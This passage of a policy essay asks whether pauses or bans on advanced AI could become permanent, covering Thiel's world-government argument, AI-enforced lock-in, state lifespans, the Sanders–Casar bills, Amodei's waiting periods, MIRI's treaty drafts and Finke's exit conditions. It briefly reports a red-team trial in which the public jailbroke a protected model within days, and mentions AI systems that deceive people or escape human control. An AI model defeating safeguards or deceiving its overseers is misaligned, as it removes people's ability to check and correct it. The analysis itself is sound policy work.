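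In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel discussed two stories from the early 1900s, one by Vladimir Solovyov and one by Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic leader takes over the world. He thinks both plots have the same flaw, which is that they don't explain why everyone submits. Solovyov and Benson could not imagine weapons on the scale that existed after 1945. Thiel answers that the Antichrist would now take power "by talking about Armageddon all the time".

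Thiel argues that people frightened of nuclear war, pandemics or AI would accept a world government in exchange for safety. In a 2025 interview quoted by The New World, he called this "the default political solution" to such risks. He told the Hoover Institution that to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, the government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". It would have no outside check on its power, and nobody could leave. He compares it to East Germany without an escape route.

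Thiel also thinks that stagnation would help bring about such a state. He accepts that new technologies are dangerous but thinks a society without growth is more dangerous, because people in it can gain only at one another's expense, which pushes politics towards totalitarianism. If he is right, a ban that stopped growth could help create the government that made the ban permanent.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, adds that Thiel sees the campaigners he criticises as unwitting helpers of a later ruler, who could take over the treaties and coordinated moratoriums they help to build. Lichtenberg attributes much of this to Thiel's essay with Sam Wolfe, but *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and doesn't discuss moratoriums, so the interviews are a better guide to the political argument.

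The years after 1945 are a fair test of that argument and count against it. The fear was intense, and serious people proposed a world authority. Bertrand Russell wanted one with "irresistible military power", in a 1961 passage that AI Impacts quotes. In 1946 the United States proposed an international agency to control dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Governments later settled for limited treaties and kept their own armies and, in several cases, nuclear weapons.

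But eighty years is a short record here too. If fear had a 1 percent chance of producing a world government each year, there would still be a 45 percent chance of seeing none in eighty years.

Thiel himself doubts that such a government would last. In his account of the biblical order of events, the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon follows anyway, because "the one world state doesn't work". That would be a different catastrophe from permanent stagnation.

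### Persuading forty generations

Heninger doubts that a global police state would be more likely than ordinary rules to last a thousand years. In his model, people build an institution that lasts a generation, then have to convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. If even the elite stop believing in the police state, nobody will maintain it. He therefore expects a less forceful but more persuasive institution to have a better chance of lasting that long.

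A thousand years is about forty generations. If each has a 90 percent chance of keeping a ban, the chance that all forty do is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, the chance that all forty do rises to 67 percent. Controlling schools and punishing dissent would matter mainly by raising each generation's chance of keeping the ban, and a small increase would have a large effect over a thousand years.

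Modern dictatorships give mixed evidence about how much such control can achieve. The Soviet Union ran its schools and newspapers for about seventy years, until its leaders loosened the controls and the state collapsed. North Korea has kept similar controls since 1948. Both countries had richer neighbours or rivals whose example undermined official teaching, but a world authority would have no such neighbours or rivals.

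The Catholic Church's ban on lending at interest comes closer to Heninger's idea of a restraint that lasts because people believe in it. The ban concerned a financial practice, not a technology, but the Church taught it for well over a thousand years. The Church nevertheless outlasted the ban. Lenders found ways around it, theologians allowed more and more exceptions, and in the 1830s Rome told confessors not to trouble people who charged moderate interest.

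### Institutions that AI preserves

Advanced AI might remove the need to persuade anyone. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do nearly everything people can would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors interpret the rules differently. The founders of an AI institution could store its goals in digital minds. If a hard case came up centuries later, the institution could run a stored mind and ask what the founders would have wanted. AI systems could also do the work of officials, soldiers and police, so the institution would not depend on people who might lose faith in it.

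The institution could protect the stored minds by comparing copies and correcting any that differed. Suppose that between two checks each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given place, and that errors in different copies are independent. The chance that a majority of copies are wrong at that place is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. Each extra pair of copies makes a wrong majority much less likely, and copying takes few resources.

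The argument requires AI that reliably pursues the goals the institution's founders give it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. The institution would also need enough strength to defeat any rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest it could get that strength if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They argue that such an institution is technically feasible, which doesn't mean anyone will build one.

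The enforcers of a ban on advanced AI could not use this tool unless they exempted themselves. One authority would then have a monopoly on AI development, and it might continue to invent things while forbidding everyone else to do so. A permanent ban on other technologies, enforced by advanced AI, is easier to imagine than a permanent ban on AI itself. The same methods could preserve a condition for ending a ban as faithfully as the ban itself.

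### How long states have lasted

If people continue to run governments, the lifespans of past states are some of the best evidence on whether a world authority could last. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied these lifespans with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. If states didn't age, young and old ones would be equally likely to end in the following year.

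Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The data covered 324 states, from early civilisations in the Americas to Chinese dynasties. In people, by contrast, the risk of death doubles every six or seven years and keeps rising. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar pattern for states in a second database of 291 societies.

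Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible causes including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that extract wealth from the population. States may also recover more slowly as they age. Resilience cites the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, which went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time.

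Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes two smaller studies that had found other patterns. In a study of 42 empires, the risk of collapse stayed constant with age. In a study of 22 Chinese dynasties, lifespans followed a power law, which is closer to the second formula above. The larger study is better evidence, but none of the three suggests that states become safe from collapse once they are old enough. Even a constant risk makes collapse almost certain eventually. At an illustrative 0.5 percent a year, a state that had already lasted two centuries would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting another thousand years.

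A state's rules can outlast it. Kemp's dates often mark a change of ruling family or political form, such as Rome's shift from republic to empire, and a ban could easily survive either. A state can also survive by dropping old rules. Tim Lenton, who co-wrote the study, told Washington State University that some societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

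Premodern states also had neighbours that could annex them, which a world government would not. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of Old World history in which about 30 percent of states collapsed from within and expanding neighbours annexed the rest. But all of the largest simulated empires collapsed from within, because their populations grew until too many members of the elite were competing for too few positions. This is only weak evidence that a modern world government would do the same, because the simulation assumed that agrarian states break down in this way.

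### Whether decay would end a restraint

In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks whether a world government would decay even without enemies, and compares it with other systems that tend to become rigid. When programmers keep adding features to a large piece of software, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, and every further change takes more work. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but eventually somebody throws it away and writes a new program. Legal systems become tangled similarly, though the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law, and Napoleon later adapted Justinian's code.

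Hanson contrasts these with systems that keep improving even as their parts decay. Animals die but life goes on evolving, and an industry with many competing firms continues to innovate as old ones fade. He leaves open which kind a world government would resemble. It might avoid the problem by staying simple and letting its parts run independently, but if it became rigid, no competitor could replace it.

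Rigidity and weakness would affect a ban in opposite ways. A rigid government is less likely to repeal it, and a weak one is more likely to collapse and take the ban with it. With invented rates, the effects might look like this:

| World government | Yearly chance of repeal | Yearly chance of collapse | Average time until the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and flexible | 2% | 0.5% | 40 years |
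| Old and rigid, but still strong | 0.2% | 0.5% | About 140 years |
| Old, rigid and weak | 0.2% | 2% | About 45 years |

Evidence from companies suggests that the middle row is possible. Hanson notes that older firms grow more slowly but don't seem to die at a higher rate. *The mortality of companies*, one of the studies he cites, describes earlier findings that company lifespans in Italy, Spain and France roughly fit a constant risk of death. A world government like that would innovate less and less without becoming much more likely to fall. The ban would last longer, and the stagnation around it would deepen. Both would still end unless something also brought the government's chance of collapse close to zero.

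A world government that never decayed could be worse. Hanson has proposed futarchy, in which voters choose a measure of success and betting markets predict which policies will achieve it. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader worried that a world run this way would become "a competent optimizer for mediocrity" by settling on stability and comfort as its goals.

A collapse might not restart progress immediately, either. When the palace kingdoms of Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no other literate society to learn from. But people in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico each invented writing independently, so even a loss that severe would probably not be permanent.

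## How a pause on AI could be written so that it ends

A ban with a workable exit can end without a government collapsing first. People now proposing restraints on AI can write such an exit in advance, and some have. By early December 2026, no legislature or group of states had adopted their proposals. Some of the proposals would lapse if no one acted, while others would continue.

### The bills in Congress

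Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez's bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, would halt construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. If Congress could not agree on safeguards or on repeal, the halt would stay in place. The 1994 rifle ban, by contrast, ended because Congress did not renew it.

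The Senate version (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*) quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to ban superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". The bill cites this call as a reason to act, not as a legal test for ending the moratorium.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’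 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The summary gives no deadline for the rules, so the length of the pause would depend on whoever ran the agency. An administration that liked the pause could take years to write the rules, and one that disliked it could issue weak rules as fast as the law allowed. The two American pauses on gain-of-function research had a similar condition for ending, and officials were slow to meet it both times.

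The line between the temporary pause and the permanent ban is also unclear. The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that, on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. But if officials read these definitions broadly, the permanent ban would leave companies little to resume when the pause ended.

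In American law, a "permanent" ban lasts only until Congress repeals it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so 41 senators could usually protect the ban from repeal. The same rule makes the ban hard to adopt. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Parekh noted in *AI* (2026) that Democrats take over both houses in January, but President Trump opposes strict controls on AI and could veto the bill.

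### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

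Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states might build it first, that its benefits are great, and that careful companies can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic also makes its money from these systems, so a pause would cost it a great deal.

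The essay proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Each wait would end automatically, but an agency could extend it substantially, and without an upper limit, it could extend the wait until it worked as a ban. Amodei also wants thresholds that block the training or release of more capable models unless safety has improved to match. These thresholds have no time limit and would hold for as long as safety lagged behind.

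For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. If it takes six more generations of models to reach an AI nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two Amodei hopes for. The actual delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

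Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and is withholding general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. According to Parekh, Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests four conditions for lifting its restrictions:

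- Alignment researchers have a record, going back years, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing AI or spreading it to dangerous hands.
- A single AI project, monitored by the whole world, is proceeding with due caution.

The drafters add that world leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems. Each extra condition would make the pause harder to end. If four independent conditions each had a 70 percent chance of being met within twenty years, the chance of meeting all four would be 24 percent. With eight conditions it would be 6 percent. Meeting one condition would probably help with others, so the real chances would be somewhat better.

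The condition about expert agreement may be hard to meet, because nobody could test the methods on a superintelligent system while the ban forbade building one. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a very capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. MIRI's drafters think the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so they want the problems solved beforehand. If Bostrom is right, researchers under a ban might wait a very long time for a consensus.

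A second draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has an unlimited duration and no conditions for ending. A third of the members would have to support considering an amendment, and any single member could then reject it. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack its facilities. The reason given in the annotations for these barriers is that one country's departure could start a race.

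The same draft has an easier way to loosen the rules. A council of fifteen states could raise the limits on training by a majority of those voting, so if only ten attended, six votes would be enough. But the treaty organisation's director-general would have to propose the change, and the council could not repeal the ban on superintelligence. The director-general could also change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would be a security risk. That power would mostly be used to tighten the limits, which would make them somewhat easier to tighten than to loosen.

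In the MIRI report, by contrast, the governing council starts with only the United States and China. The two could then agree to lift the restrictions, although either could presumably block this.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When the restraint would end | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | Construction of new AI data centres | When Congress passes safeguards | It continues |
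| Sanders and Casar's pause | Development of advanced AI | When a new agency has rules and reviews | It continues |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Only on repeal | It continues |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve the next | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | It ends |
| MIRI's report | Large training runs and some research | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | It continues |
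| Treaty draft on the book's website | Much the same | No stated end | It continues |

### Three pauses and their competitors

Bostrom ranks pauses by their risk of becoming permanent, and his ranking depends on who doesn't take part. A company pausing alone can do so only for as long as its lead lasts. According to figures that Parekh takes from Amodei, leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a developer using up its lead. Bostrom thinks that if the case for caution were very strong, the next company might agree to stop as well, but sooner or later another would catch up.

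Each country that joins a pause lengthens the time before a competitor outside it can catch up. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only China joined, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Once every capable country has joined and inspectors can catch anyone who cheats, no competitor remains to end the pause.

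A government moratorium can outlast any company's lead, though developers abroad will eventually catch up. Unlike a company's voluntary pause, it also creates officials and procedures that may remain after the original reason for it is gone. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where the public would see less of it and someone might use AI to seize power. An international ban without such exemptions could avoid that danger. A loosely enforced ban would be easier to escape, but development would then continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

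Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the United States and China, if they were in a close race, could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. Both sides would have time to deal with urgent safety problems without having to trust each other's word, and the pause would not need a permanent worldwide authority.

A pause that is unlikely to become permanent isn't necessarily the best one. If a company pauses only for as long as its lead over competitors allows, the pause will last weeks or months, which is of little use to someone who thinks alignment will take decades.

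### How Finke scores the exits

Finke examined how eight comparable treaties or groups of treaties end: the START nuclear arms agreements, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987. Some have end dates and all have rules for leaving, but none sets how much the danger must fall before the whole treaty ends.

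Several of these agreements have ended anyway. Any one country could end the naval treaty for everybody by giving notice, and Japan did so in 1934. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002. New START, the last of the nuclear arms agreements, ran for ten years and was then extended once, for five more. None of them ended because its members agreed that the danger was over, so an AI treaty with a safety test for ending it would be new.

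Finke imagines a treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would relax it by raising the cap in steps. He judges each possible condition for doing so on four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when people try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that it has been met.
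- Sovereignty is how much freedom each country keeps to leave if it changes its mind.
- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
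| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, for example with cyberattacks or lost jobs.

The ranking depends on how much each criterion counts. If low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3 points and all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit ranks first with 9 points, and preparedness gets 8. Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If those get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, preparedness ranks first with 23 points, and the time limit gets 19. The points and weights are only illustrative, but they show why Finke doesn't simply recommend a date.

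Finke recommends a treaty that combines a fixed term with conditions for raising the cap. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems out of human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

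The notice period is short because a country outside the treaty might suddenly start to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider overtook them. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

### Who could block or game the exit

Under Finke's plan, a deadlock over the conditions seems to end the treaty, whereas a deadlock keeps the whaling moratorium in place. This protects against a pause that continues only because nobody can agree, but it gives great power to any member that wants to race, which could end the pause by blocking agreement. NATO and China would make 33 members. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting the conditions, there would be about an 18 percent chance that all of them would accept. The real odds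 would be better because many would follow the United States, and Finke suggests that a smaller group could decide if unanimity looked unlikely.

The plan also allows the pause to become permanent, because the members could accept a test that no company can pass. The five-year limit ensures only that somebody writes a test. Requiring members to vote again on the test by a set date would close this gap.

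If the cap expires on a fixed date, companies can buy chips beforehand and plan enormous training runs to start as soon as it ends. Finke notes that the treaty might then have to restrict these preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. Certainty about the expiry date best prevents a permanent pause, but it also gives companies more reason to prepare, which encourages a race.

Raising the cap in steps would help. Suppose that by the end of the fifth year, companies could train systems with 1,000 times as much computing power as the cap allowed. If governments removed the cap at once, that jump could come in one training run. If they doubled the cap every six months, the same increase would take ten steps over five years, and governments could stop raising it if something went wrong. But very slow increases would bring back Matthew Barnett's worry that a moratorium can be indefinite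 in practice.

If ending the pause requires agreement from 18 members of a 20-person expert panel, any three members can keep the pause in place, and whoever appoints the panel has a good chance of deciding the result. Governments might also disagree with the panel about which risks matter, since one government could worry mainly about unemployment and another about extinction.

A technical test gives the panel less discretion, but companies would have strong reasons to pass it without making their systems safe. Finke describes a trial in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier trial would have loosened its limits too soon.

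A mathematical proof of safety would be harder to fake, but many developers think it isn't achievable for today's systems. A proof would also cover only what the written requirement specified.

Waiting for a period without incidents has other weaknesses. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, more than one a day, so a requirement of literally zero would probably never be met. Someone who wanted to keep the restraint could deliberately cause incidents, and a company that wanted it lifted could hide them. Finke mainly objects that a quiet period under the cap would provide little evidence about the more powerful systems companies would build afterwards.

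If ending the ban required a global AI project, any country whose participation was essential could keep the ban in force by refusing to join. The project would also become very powerful and would need rules for its own pauses. Withdrawal is harder to block, because the departing country decides for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving. Other governments can dispute that decision, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but their objections did not stop it from testing a nuclear weapon three years later.

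### The case against an early exit

Supporters of a long ban reply that ending it too early would defeat its purpose. MIRI's drafters accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be long enough. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten than a short one that leaders must fight to extend. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to driving slightly more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

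Not every supporter of the American ban is calling for a permanent one. Cappelletti reports that a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future".

Governments that end a pause too early can sometimes reinstate it, as the United States did when it suspended gain-of-function funding again. They could do the same with AI if the first dangerous system caused only a limited accident. But if the system spread copies of itself or killed everyone, a new pause would come too late. This is the best argument against letting a treaty expire because its members have failed to agree.

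### Can a mistaken pause be undone?

The reply also depends on the claim that people can undo a mistaken pause but not extinction. Extinction is plainly irreversible, but whether a pause can be undone depends on what people lose while it lasts and on whether it ever ends.

Even a temporary pause could cause permanent harm, because people would die during it whom superintelligence might have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's count, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 0.75 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a ten-year pause, the threshold is about 7.5 points. These thresholds are probably too high, because even a superintelligent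 system would need time to prevent most deaths. Counting future generations as well would make them far lower.

A pause can do other lasting damage. Bostrom worries that if governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people will be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. An overhang could also make the restart more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

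The chance of permanence can be tested with a simple model. Let p be the risk of extinction if companies go ahead now, s the risk that remains after a pause, and q the chance that the pause never ends. If never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, pausing would be better when

(1 − q)(1 − s) > 1 − p

But a world without superintelligence could still be full of good lives, so in the last column it is assumed to be worth half as much as a world where superintelligence goes well. All the numbers are invented.

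| Risk now | Risk after a pause | Pausing is better if the chance of permanence is below | The same, if a permanent halt is half as good as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| 50% | 5% | 47% | 100% |

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can accept a considerable chance of never getting it, but someone who puts the danger at 10 percent should care a great deal about how the pause ends. The argument from reversibility is therefore weakest for the bans that are hardest to lift, such as the treaty on the book's website.
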